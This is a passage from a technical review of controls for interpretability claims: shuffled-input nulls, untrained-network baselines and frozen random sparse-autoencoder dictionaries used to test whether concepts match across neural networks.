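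| Time | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 228 |
| Countries | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 21 |
| Nature | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 51 |

The values of 0.00 are rounded, since 1,000 shuffles cannot give a value below 0.001. "Countries" failed the test although it scored higher than "Nature", which passed. "Countries" has only 21 pairs, and with so few, SVCCA scores on shuffled data are higher and more variable. A fixed cut-off at 0.35 would have accepted "Countries" and rejected "Nature". A test on 21 pairs can easily miss a moderate similarity, so the failure does not show that the two models represent countries differently. In a comparison of two smaller models, Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, "Countries" had 32 pairs and passed with a score of 0.72.

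### Shuffling before or after selection

In these tests, shuffling starts after pairing and filtering. The result may still include the selection effect, depending on which score the analyst reports.

The random latents that fire on five tokens each show the worst case. When each is matched with its best partner, the average correlation is about 0.21. If the analyst then shuffles the finished pairs, the average drops to zero, so the result looks overwhelmingly significant even though both dictionaries are pure noise. Keeping only pairs correlated above 0.3 makes the problem worse, because nearly 1,200 latents remain and their average is 0.4, against zero for shuffled pairs. If the analyst instead shuffled the tokens first and repeated the search, the baseline would be 0.21 every time, or 0.4 with the filter, and the original matches would look no better than chance.

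Chance matches are less of a problem for Lan and colleagues, because they choose pairs by the correlation of activations but compute SVCCA on output vectors. Two features firing together by chance would not by itself align their vectors, so chance pairs should lower the score. Their results support this, since some sets of pairs had an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03. Repeating the search on shuffled tokens would probably yield nearly random pairs and a baseline near the one they report. The number of pairs that pass the filters could still differ, which matters for small groups.

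A score of 0.70 describes only the pairs that passed the filters, not the whole dictionary. For one pair of Pythia layers, removing the latents that shared a partner raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. If an analyst tries several filters and keeps the one with the highest score, shuffling the final pairs does not account for that choice.

Another test by Lan and colleagues has the same problem. To show that groups such as "Emotions" are special, they compared each group with randomly chosen sets of latents of the same size, and every group passed at every layer. But only the groups consist of well-correlated pairs, so any well-correlated set might have passed, whatever its meaning. They leave the missing control for future work, which is a comparison with equally large sets of correlated pairs that have no common topic.

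### What both models inherit from the inputs

Even a complete permutation null tests the weak hypothesis that the two sets of activations are unrelated. When two networks process the same photographs, their activations are almost always related, because both networks react to what is in the photographs. Shuffling destroys both the agreement that comes from learning the same concepts and the agreement that comes from seeing the same inputs, so a low p-value cannot distinguish between them.

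In the earlier boat example, the false match between P's sail concept and Q's sky concept passes the test with the lowest possible p-value. With 100 patches of each of the four kinds, the original columns correlate perfectly, while shuffled columns typically correlate within 0.05 of zero. The match would still pass with more shuffles or a stricter correction.

Text has the same problem. If a latent in each of two language models fires only on the word "however", the two latents will match almost perfectly. Two lookup tables with an entry for each word would also match almost perfectly, with no language model involved.

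A restricted permutation can help if the analyst knows which property of the inputs to suspect. Shuffling the boat patches only among those with a blue sky, and separately among those without, leaves both columns unchanged. Every null score and the p-value are then 1.00, which correctly shows that this test set contains no evidence of a match beyond the sky. For text, an analyst could shuffle only among occurrences of the same word, so that any agreement above the null has to come from context. This approach controls only for properties the analyst thinks of, and nobody can list everything that two models might pick up from a million images.

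In their one test with shared inputs, Gröger and colleagues fed the same random noise through two unrelated random networks and found that the calibrated similarity stayed at zero. Random noise lacks the features of natural inputs, such as skies or recurring words, that both networks could react to. Measuring how much agreement natural inputs produce requires running them through a network that has learned nothing, which is why Lan and colleagues included a language model with randomised weights.

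## Running the comparison on untrained networks

A random-network control keeps the architecture, the inputs and every step of the analysis, but replaces the trained weights with random ones. Because the weights are untrained, anything the method finds must come from the architecture, the method itself or patterns in the data, such as blue skies and recurring words, and a permutation null cannot isolate these sources.

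The two nulls can give very different results. *PhysSAE* (Patil, R A and Honnavar, 2026) studied small networks that solve equations from physics. Each network takes a position and a time and returns the value of the solution there. The paper tested whether the activations encode quantities such as the steepness of the solution. Shuffling such a quantity across positions and times turns a smooth surface into noise. Networks of this kind compute smooth functions even with random weights, so every quantity passed the permutation test by more than five standard deviations.

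The researchers therefore used a harder test, in which they ran the same analysis on five untrained networks and at least 15 networks trained on other equations, and counted a result only if it exceeded 95% of the results from these networks. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves, a linear readout of the trained network's last hidden layer explained 66% of the variance in the equation's diffusion term. The figure was below 8% for 95% of the comparison networks.

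### Earlier controls on saliency maps and probes

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used random weights to test saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. They randomised the classifier block by block, from the output to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised single layers on their own. Maps made from plain gradients changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model.

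For some other methods, the result depended on the similarity measure. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had random weights. A rank correlation that ignored the signs of the pixel values also remained high, but one that included the signs fell to about zero almost immediately.

Later work extended the test and found limits to it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied it to models that locate objects in images. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the outcome depends on the images, and Guided Backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that the outcome also depends on how the weights are randomised.

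Language researchers used a similar control for probes, small classifiers that predict a property such as part of speech from a model's activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work from 2018 and 2019 in which probes were surprisingly accurate even when the embeddings (the vectors that represent words or tokens inside a language model) were randomised.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

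Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the control on SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with all its weights redrawn at random, using the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
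- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place
- the model as it was at initialisation, before any training
- a negative control, which keeps the trained weights but gives each token a new random vector every time it occurs, so that no word has a consistent representation

Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, with 32 latents active at a time. The researchers sampled 100 latents from each SAE and scored them automatically. They gave a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, the text passages that activated a latent most strongly, and it generated an explanation of what the latent responds to. In the main test, called fuzzing, the model then received passages with some tokens marked and used the explanation to predict whether the latent fires on those tokens. A score of 0.5 means the explanation is no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates right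 from wrong markings perfectly.

For the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the negative control stayed near chance. A second test, in which the language model picks out whole passages that activate the latent, gave similar results. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random and trained models about equally well. For the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower on interpretability than the trained versions.

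Randomly redrawn weights, which keep the scale of the trained ones, gave results closer to the trained model's than the original initialisation did. A researcher who used only the original initialisation would therefore have overestimated how much training contributes.

The examples in the paper suggest why latents from random networks score so well. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent fires on the word "trainers", whether it refers to tennis coaches, training equipment or Asics shoes. Such a latent is easy to explain, although the network has learned nothing about any of these things. It needs only the same token to enter the network as the same vector each time, which the negative control prevents.

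Heap and colleagues offer two possible mechanisms. The first is that text is already sparse, since any passage contains only a few of all possible words, and that random layers preserve this. Suppose an input x combines a few active entries of a long list z, so that x = Dz. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The random layer changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the sparse list z the same, so an SAE could in principle recover z after the layer as well as before. The second possible mechanism is that random layers make activations sparser. In small experiments, SAEs needed fewer active latents to reconstruct word vectors after the vectors had passed through a random two-layer network. The paper leaves open which mechanism explains the results for Pythia.

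### Measures that separate trained from random

Single-word latents also point to a way of telling the two kinds of network apart. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. If p_t is the share of its total activation that falls on token t in its top examples, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_t · ln p_t

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four tokens has an entropy of about 1.39. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random ones it was mostly lower and did not rise.

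The negative control had the highest entropy of all, with latents that fired on many unrelated tokens, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. The trained model differed in having latents with both high entropy and a good explanation, whereas in the random versions explanations got worse as entropy increased. Matches between latents that respond to several different words and still have an accurate explanation are therefore the most useful place to look for evidence of learned shared concepts.

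Training may also affect the geometry of the dictionary. EleutherAI, a research group, trained SAEs with the same recipe and data on the language model SmolLM2-135M and on a randomly initialised copy. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) measured how much the concept vectors in each dictionary interfere with one another in a linear readout, relative to the minimum possible for a dictionary of that size. Across the ten layers compared, the ratio was at most 1.0065 for the random copy and at least 1.0105 for the trained model. This result comes from a single pair of models, and the measure does not show what any concept means.

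Other extraction methods find few or no features in random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for features in the raw dimensions of a model's activations, without training an SAE. It tested randomly initialised versions of three models. None of 175 candidate features reached its cut-off score of 0.75 in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, and 11 did in Mistral 7B. Average scores were still above the chance level of 0.5, at about 0.6 to 0.7. The paper attributes this to similarities between the input embeddings that survive random projections. It used only one random seed, so the variation between random networks is unknown.

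Heap and colleagues mention two earlier SAE studies that also found clear differences, one by Bricken and colleagues on single-layer language models and one by Karvonen and colleagues on models trained on chess games. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from text because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, is not necessarily rare in the data, whereas most words are. Whether random networks pass a test thus depends on the data, the model size and the extraction method, so a result for Pythia does not necessarily hold for a vision model or for NMF.

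### The dead salmon and the random BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity appeared to predict the emotional content. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the effect with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones. The input is 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, labelled as positive or negative. For each layer, the analysis averages the activations over each sentence and finds the directions along which these averages vary most. Several of these directions correlated with the sentiment label at p < 0.05. The paper notes that a correction for multiple testing would probably remove these correlations.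 But a probe trained on a whole layer also predicted sentiment better than chance, which multiple testing doesn't explain.

The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can go wrong:

- The estimate is unreliable, for example because of a small sample or uncorrected tests.
- Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
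- The measured quantity is not what the claim is about.

The random BERT result has two problems. The tests were uncorrected, and the claim goes beyond the measurement, since a probe shows that sentiment can be read from the activations, not that the network computes it. Random-network controls help with the second problem, but they do not resolve the ambiguity between incompatible explanations, which the paper treats as the deeper problem. In concept extraction, this ambiguity arises because many pairs of U and W fit the same activations, however much the trained network differs from a random one.

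The proposed test runs the whole analysis on many random networks, ranks the trained network's result among theirs, and computes a p-value with the same formula used for shuffles. The paper's appendix reports this test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

For sentiment in BERT, now tested with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. The trained model's advantage over the random networks did grow in the later layers, so the result doesn't rule out a learned contribution. For parts of speech, only the middle layers remained significantly better than the random networks, and the effects were much smaller than against a baseline that always guesses the most common label.

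The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the end, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. The 45% reflects the embeddings' training on text, so the comparison measures what the later layers add to a representation that already contains some geography.

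### A trained model against its randomised copy

These studies apply the same method to trained and random networks and compare the scores. Lan and colleagues matched the concepts themselves. They trained one set of SAEs on Pythia-70m and another on a copy with random weights but the original embeddings. They then compared the two sets on 40,000 tokens, using the same procedure as for trained models.

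The SAEs reconstructed both networks well, explaining on average 75% of the variance for the trained one and 71% for the random one. But the similarity between their latents was very low for every pair of layers, and only about 1% of the latent pairs passed the filters. Lan and colleagues conclude that their method detects structure that the models compute, not only the sparsity of text. The shared embeddings make this conclusion somewhat stronger, because they could have made the two networks look more alike.

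The fair comparison for the 1% figure is with the other SAEs that Lan and colleagues trained themselves, which kept only 2 to 4% of pairs even when both models were trained. With 32,768 latents, that is about 330 surviving pairs against 650 to 1,300, a difference of two to four times. Comparisons between public SAEs kept 20 to 30% of pairs, which would make the difference twenty to thirty times. Lan and colleagues attribute the higher survival to training data, since the public SAEs were trained on about 8 billion tokens and their own on 100 million.

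The similarity scores have the same weakness. Two SAEs trained on the same Pythia-70m with different random seeds had an average similarity of only 0.376 between matching layers, and almost zero between some of the later layers. If SAEs of this quality often score low against each other on the same trained model, a low score against a random network is only weak evidence that the two networks differ. Repeating the experiment with SAEs trained on billions of tokens would settle this.

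The experiment also lacks a control that compares two random networks. It shows that a random network does not resemble a trained one, but two random networks could still resemble each other. Each could have a latent for "trainers" and another for "papers", and these would match across the networks because they fire on the same words. Neither Lan and colleagues nor Heap and colleagues matched the latents of two random networks.

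### Which weights to randomise and which networks to pair

The different controls answer different questions:

| Control | Question |
|---|---|
| Redraw all weights | Can the inputs, the architecture and the extraction method produce this result without training? |
| Redraw all weights except the embeddings | Do the trained layers add anything to what the embeddings contain? |
| Redraw the weights of one block | Does the concept depend on what this block learned? |
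| Use an early checkpoint | Did the concept appear only later in training? |
| Compare two random networks | How many shared and exclusive concepts does the method report when neither network has learned anything? |
| Compare a trained network with a random one | How well can an untrained network match this particular concept? |

Redrawing one block's weights gives the later layers inputs unlike any they saw in training, so a concept may disappear from those layers even if the block had nothing to do with it. In a transformer, a concept may also survive because information can bypass the block. An early checkpoint avoids the unnatural inputs and is usually a stricter baseline than random weights. But if a concept is already present in the checkpoint, the result does not show whether it was learned early or never needed learning.

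The most direct baseline for an overall similarity score is a pair of random networks with the same two architectures. Suppose two trained models have an average match score of 0.70. Shuffling the inputs gives a threshold of 0.10, but the highest score among 20 pairs of random networks is 0.60. With the calibration formula of Gröger and colleagues, the similarity is 0.67 relative to the shuffles but only 0.25 relative to the random networks, which would mean that most of the apparent agreement arises without training.

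For a single concept, the comparison between a trained and a random network is more informative. In the boat example, the false match between P's sail concept and Q's sky concept passed the permutation test. An untrained network would probably also react differently to blue patches than to other patches. If the extraction turned this reaction into a concept, that concept would correlate with P's sail concept at 1.00, just as Q's sky concept does. The analyst would then see that a network can produce this match without having learned anything about sails.

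But the control would reject the match even if Q had a sail concept, because its coefficients on these images would be identical. A failed test therefore means that these images cannot show whether Q learned the concept, not that the match is false.

The main practical obstacle is the amount of compute required. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20 random networks, and each needs its own dictionary. Patil and colleagues could do this because their networks had only five hidden layers of 128 units. Heap and colleagues repeated their experiments with five random seeds, but only for the smallest Pythia model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the opposite control, keeping the trained network and randomising the dictionary.

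### Structure in the data and learned structure

Calling the concepts in a random network artefacts is arguably unfair, because the latent for "trainers" correctly indicates that the word is present. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that a random network performs basic computation by preserving or amplifying the sparse structure of its inputs, and that an SAE might describe this computation faithfully. They claim only that a high average interpretability score does not show that a network has learned something complex.

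The objection is sound. Two models can both have a concept without both having learned it. This matters most for claims about convergence, such as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which concern what training does to models. If a concept matches as well between random networks as between trained ones, it is not evidence of convergence. The distinction matters less when the only question is whether a concept is still present after an update.

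The control can also be too strict. Recognising the word "however" requires no training, but a trained model may have learned to use that information to predict a contrast in the next clause. Its latent for "however" could look exactly like the one in a random network and still affect the model's predictions. Match scores and top examples cannot reveal this effect, because they depend only on when a latent fires. A researcher has to change the latent and observe what happens to the output.

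In other cases the control is too lenient. Suppose one image model has learned a concept for dogs and another a concept for leashes, and nearly every dog in the test images is on a leash. A random network is unlikely to pick out either, so the match between the two trained models would far exceed the random baseline. The models have learned different concepts, but only images of dogs without leashes or leashes without dogs would separate them.

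## Replacing learned concepts with random ones

A random-dictionary control keeps the trained network and its inputs but replaces the learned concept vectors with random ones. If the results stay the same, the extraction step added nothing to what the activations already contained.

The idea has a precedent in TCAV, a method that Kim and colleagues published in 2018 to test whether an image classifier uses a concept that the user defines with example images. To test "stripes" for the class "zebra", TCAV fits a linear boundary between a layer's activations for striped images and its activations for random images. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, and the score is the share of zebra images for which moving the activations slightly in that direction raises the zebra output. Any set of images yields such a vector, so TCAV also fits vectors to sets of random images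 and compares their scores with the concept's. Because these random vectors are fitted to real activations, they reflect the correlations between the layer's dimensions, which vectors from a random number generator do only if researchers build the correlations in.

### Freezing parts of a sparse autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues applied the control to SAEs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. An SAE has two parts that can be random: the encoder, which determines when each latent fires, and the decoder, which holds the concept vectors. The authors trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions on 500 million tokens each:

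- The frozen decoder keeps every concept vector at its random starting value. Only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder keeps the random starting weights that determine when a latent fires. Only the concept vectors learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets both parts learn, but each concept vector must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.

They measured how much of the variance in the activations each SAE reproduces, and ran three further tests. In the interpretability test, which resembles that of Heap and colleagues, a language model is given a description of a latent and has to pick out the 50 passages in a set of 100 that activate it. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates texts with and without a property, such as positive sentiment, and predicts the property from that latent alone. Causal editing copies latent values from one word to another, such as from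 "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language.

These are the averages over three seeds for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 latents active per token:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
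| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The abstract states that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baseline scores for probing and editing come from different baselines. The frozen decoder reached 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder reached 0.73 on editing but only 0.66 on probing. In this setting, no single baseline came close to the trained SAE on both.

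The strictly frozen versions were much worse at reconstruction. With JumpReLU, another type of SAE, the version with a frozen decoder explained 58% of the variance and the one with a frozen encoder explained 60%, compared with 85% for the trained SAE and 79% for the soft-frozen version.

### How close the scores are

All three tests have a baseline of 0.5, which makes some of the gaps look larger. Guessing scores 0.5 in the interpretability test and in sparse probing. The causal editing score averages two parts, whether the target fact changes and whether the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing passes only the second part, so it also scores 0.5.

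In one failed run on Llama-3-8B, a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.50 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. Even trained SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53 on that layer and on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, so the editing test can hardly distinguish a good dictionary from a useless one there. On layer 12, where the trained SAE's editing score is 0.22 above the reference point, the frozen decoder keeps about a quarter of that lead and the frozen encoder about two thirds. On probing, the frozen decoder keeps 87% of the lead.

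The trained SAEs scored significantly higher than the frozen ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With only three seeds per version, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons is weak evidence that the versions perform equally well. Most of the evidence therefore suggests that trained SAEs have a real, though often small, advantage.

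The closest thing to a published reply is *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which audits the benchmarks, cites the frozen baselines and describes itself as complementary. It evaluated one unchanged SAE five times, on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and with a similar dictionary size. Scores from two single runs of single-latent probing had to differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. Averaging over three seeds lowers that threshold, but the gap remains close to the noise. In a newer version of the probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, a difference of 0.004 is enough. Running the frozen baselines on that version would give a much clearer answer.

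Chanin also found two benchmarks on which SAEs scored worse the longer they trained. Both benchmarks remove the latents most closely tied to a property and measure the effect on probes, and the decline appeared when they removed 500 latents at once. A random dictionary could beat a trained one on such a benchmark without being a better dictionary, so the value of this control depends on how well the benchmark measures dictionary quality.

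### How random the frozen dictionaries are

Interpretability and sparse probing scores depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. The frozen-decoder and soft-frozen versions have fully trained encoders, so their good scores show that these two tests are barely sensitive to the concept vectors. The scores don't show that a dictionary without learning would do equally well.

The frozen encoder is the stricter control here, because random weights determine when its latents fire. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. The test used 200 latents chosen at random, so selecting the best of many cannot explain that 30%, which remains unexplained. Sparse probing, by contrast, searches the whole dictionary for the best latent, and the authors suggest that some of the tens of thousands of latents will correlate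 with a property by chance. They also compared trained and fully random SAEs on the image model CLIP by looking at example images. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 were clearer, but many in layers 5 and 7 were as ambiguous as the random ones.

The soft-frozen decoder produced the best editing scores, but its concept vectors are only partly random. A vector v of length 1 that has a cosine of exactly 0.8 with its random start s can be written as

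v = 0.8 s + 0.6 t

where t is any direction at right angles to s. Training is free to choose t, and the cosine between v and t is 0.6. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given start, so each vector can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature of the model. The probability of a purely random vector doing so is roughly 10⁻²²⁵.

Several latents can also represent a direction jointly. Suppose ten equally active latents have unrelated starting directions and are all tilted towards the same direction t. In their sum, the components along t add up while the random parts largely cancel, giving a cosine of 0.92 with t.

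Korznikov and colleagues, however, calculate that the probability of an arbitrary feature lying within cosine 0.8 of any of the 73,728 starting vectors is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so a soft-frozen vector will practically never coincide with the feature. This rules out exact alignment, but not the partial alignment described above.

Their experiment with tighter limits shows how much the partial alignment matters. The table combines its results with those for a fully frozen decoder and an ordinary SAE. All of these results are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with starting vectors drawn evenly from all directions. The second column follows from the geometry.

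| Minimum cosine with the start | Highest cosine with a perpendicular direction | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| no limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Letting the concept vectors turn from a cosine of 1 to 0.95 closes about 60% of the gap in explained variance and three quarters of the gap in causal editing. The paper argues that, because probing and editing scores are stable between 0.80 and 0.95, these tests cannot show that features were learned. But the large gains between 1 and 0.95 suggest that a small learned change accounts for most of the improvement in editing. Sparse probing does not improve over this range, as expected, because it does not use the concept vectors.

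The authors chose the limit of 0.8 because ordinary SAEs also stay near their random start early in training. After 5% of training, one SAE already explained 0.80 of the variance, against 0.86 at the end, although most of its concept vectors had barely changed direction. They call this lazy training. The vectors may change more with longer training. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the agreement between dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to 2.44 times the level of random dictionaries. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also reports that reconstruction can seem to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries is still within 1.5% of the random level. It is therefore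 unclear whether the frozen baselines would fall further behind after several billion tokens.

Two versions of the abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* draw different conclusions, and the experiments support the narrower one. The version on the ICML website concludes only that current metrics cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The frozen baselines establish this well for interpretability scores and single-latent probing, and less clearly for causal editing. The November 2026 version suggests that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms, which also rests on a separate experiment with artificial data.

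### Random vectors as a baseline for matches

The frozen baselines score one dictionary at a time and do not show how many matches a random dictionary would produce between two models. Korznikov and colleagues did not test crosscoders. They note that the same procedure would apply to crosscoders, but do not claim that the gaps would be similar.

Thasarathan and colleagues used random vectors as a baseline for matches. They wanted to know whether their universal SAE, trained on three vision models at once, finds the same concepts as an ordinary SAE trained on only one of them. For each model, they paired the concept vectors of the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity was above 0.5. Of the universal concepts, 38% had a match in the SAE trained on the ViT classifier,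 26% in the one trained on DINOv2 and 23% in the one trained on SigLIP.

The baseline used vectors drawn from normal distributions with the same mean and variance as each ordinary dictionary. None of these vectors had a match with cosine similarity above 0.5. The paper does not mention matching the correlations between dimensions, and the baseline appears to lack them, because the area under its similarity curve was 0.13. That is close to the best cosine of about 0.15 expected by chance for 6,144 vectors spread evenly over 768 dimensions. If the learned vectors effectively occupied only about 60 dimensions, chance matches would also reach 0.5, so the baseline's 0% may underestimate how often matches pass 0.5 by chance.

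In the frozen-decoder experiments, explained variance on layer 12 rose from 0.43 to 0.57 when Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen vectors from a distribution with the same correlations as real activations.

A study from November 2026 includes a control for this in a matching experiment. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs with different seeds on the same layer of DINOv2 or SigLIP and paired their latents with the Hungarian algorithm. For each pair, Li removed one latent's contribution from the layer, recorded how the model's output changed, and did the same for its partner. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the two changes, the pair passes when

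‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / ‖δ₁‖² ≤ 0.25

with both sums taken over a set of test images. Across three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of the pairs passed. When the second SAE had a frozen random decoder, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting did.

The frozen decoder could hardly have produced another result. Measured at the edited layer itself, the error for a pair is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of the two concept vectors, ρ is the cosine of the two latents' activations across image tokens, and r is the ratio of their strengths. Even at the most favourable r, this equals 1 − c²ρ², so a pair can pass only if cρ is at least 0.87. Random vectors reach a c of about 0.15, which puts the error near 0.98 however well the encoder learns. Li's test uses the model's output instead of the edited layer, but the two gave the same verdict on about 99% of the matched pairs.

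In a second, more demanding control, Li trained SAEs on artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution with the same correlations between dimensions as the real ones. These SAEs learn concept vectors that can follow the layer's main directions, but the data contain none of the finer structure of real images. Of 2,560 pairs with such an SAE, none passed for SigLIP and one passed for a layer of DINOv2. Correlations between dimensions therefore explain almost none of the 41% and 70% of ordinary pairs that passed in these two settings. Li did not run this control in the third setting, where only 12% of ordinary pairs passed. Thasarathan and colleagues could use the same kind of artificial data to test how many of their matches with a cosine above 0.5 would remain.

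### When a random dictionary comes close

Whether learned concepts beat random ones can also depend on how the comparison weights each concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model, Gemma-2-9B, to find corresponding items in different symbolic systems, such as the same problem in two proof languages. An SAE with 131,072 latents turns each item into a list of coefficients. The method gives rare latents more weight by multiplying each coefficient by log(N/(1 + f)), where N is the number of items and f is the number on which the latent fires. It then ranks candidates by cosine similarity.

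The control replaced the SAE's encoder with the same number of random vectors, using a threshold chosen so that about as many fired per token as in the SAE (123 against 128). Everything else stayed the same, including the weighting. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks, where an item counts 1 if its correct partner comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. The second column gives the scores from comparing the model's activations directly.

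| Task | No dictionary | Random dictionary | Learned dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes in the knowledge graphs NELL and DBpedia | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Problems in Lean and Isabelle | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Programs in seven languages | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Russian and English conference terms | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Problems in Lean and HOL Light | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Problems in Lean and Metamath | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

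The random dictionary performs almost as well as the learned one when matching is easy without any dictionary. For example, Lean and Isabelle have similar notation, and programs in different languages share variable names. The random dictionary performs much worse when the notations differ, as with Metamath. An analyst who ran the control only on the first three tasks might conclude that learning contributes little.

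Yang and colleagues wrote down their decision rule before running the control. They would keep their claim about learned features if the SAE was significantly ahead of the random dictionary on at least 12 of 16 results, and would describe the method as mere rarity weighting if the random dictionary was within noise on at least 8. The SAE was ahead in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied on C# programs. Other baselines can be stronger than the random dictionary. For Metamath, comparing the text of the problems without any language model scored 0.62.

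Without the rarity weighting, the learned dictionary did worse than the random one on several tasks. It scored 0.25 to the random dictionary's 0.45 on Russian and English terms, and 0.10 to 0.16 on Lean and Metamath. A few learned latents fire on almost every input and dominate the cosine similarity. One of them, labelled "mathematical or programming notation", fires on 99% of tokens in a large text collection and was among the five largest contributions in 99% of the matches examined.

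The same could happen when researchers compare two networks. If a match score weights every latent equally, a few very common latents can hide the learned dictionary's advantage, and the control would wrongly suggest that extraction contributes nothing. Running the control with and without rarity weighting would reveal this.

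## Comparing a model with itself and with a retrained copy

Random networks and random dictionaries show how high a match score can be without learned concepts. Researchers also need a comparison with no difference to find, so they can judge how low a score must be to indicate a difference. The score from this comparison is the reproducibility ceiling. For SAEs, the ceiling is often far below 1 because training an SAE twice on the same model produces two different dictionaries.

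### From one dictionary to two models

A study can build up to a comparison between two different models by letting one more thing vary at each step. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards Universality* for two small language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Pythia is a transformer, while Mamba has no attention and carries information through the text in a running state. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on each layer of both models, ran a million tokens through the models, and recorded each Pythia latent's highest correlation with any Mamba latent. They repeated the search with a second set of SAEs for the same Pythia model, and with SAEs for a Pythia model trained from a different random seed.

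| Comparison | What varies in addition | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary with itself | Nothing | 1 (by definition) |
| Two dictionaries from one model | The random seed of the SAE | 0.81 |
| Two models that differ only in training seed | The model's starting weights and data order | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | The architecture | 0.74 |

The Pythia–Mamba score is 0.26 below a perfect match. A new SAE seed accounts for 0.19 of that, a new model seed for another 0.05, and the change of architecture for 0.02. Without the two middle rows, a reader might have attributed the whole gap to the architecture. The 0.02 may be a slight underestimate, because Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia 12, so each latent had twice as many candidate matches in Mamba as in the retrained Pythia.

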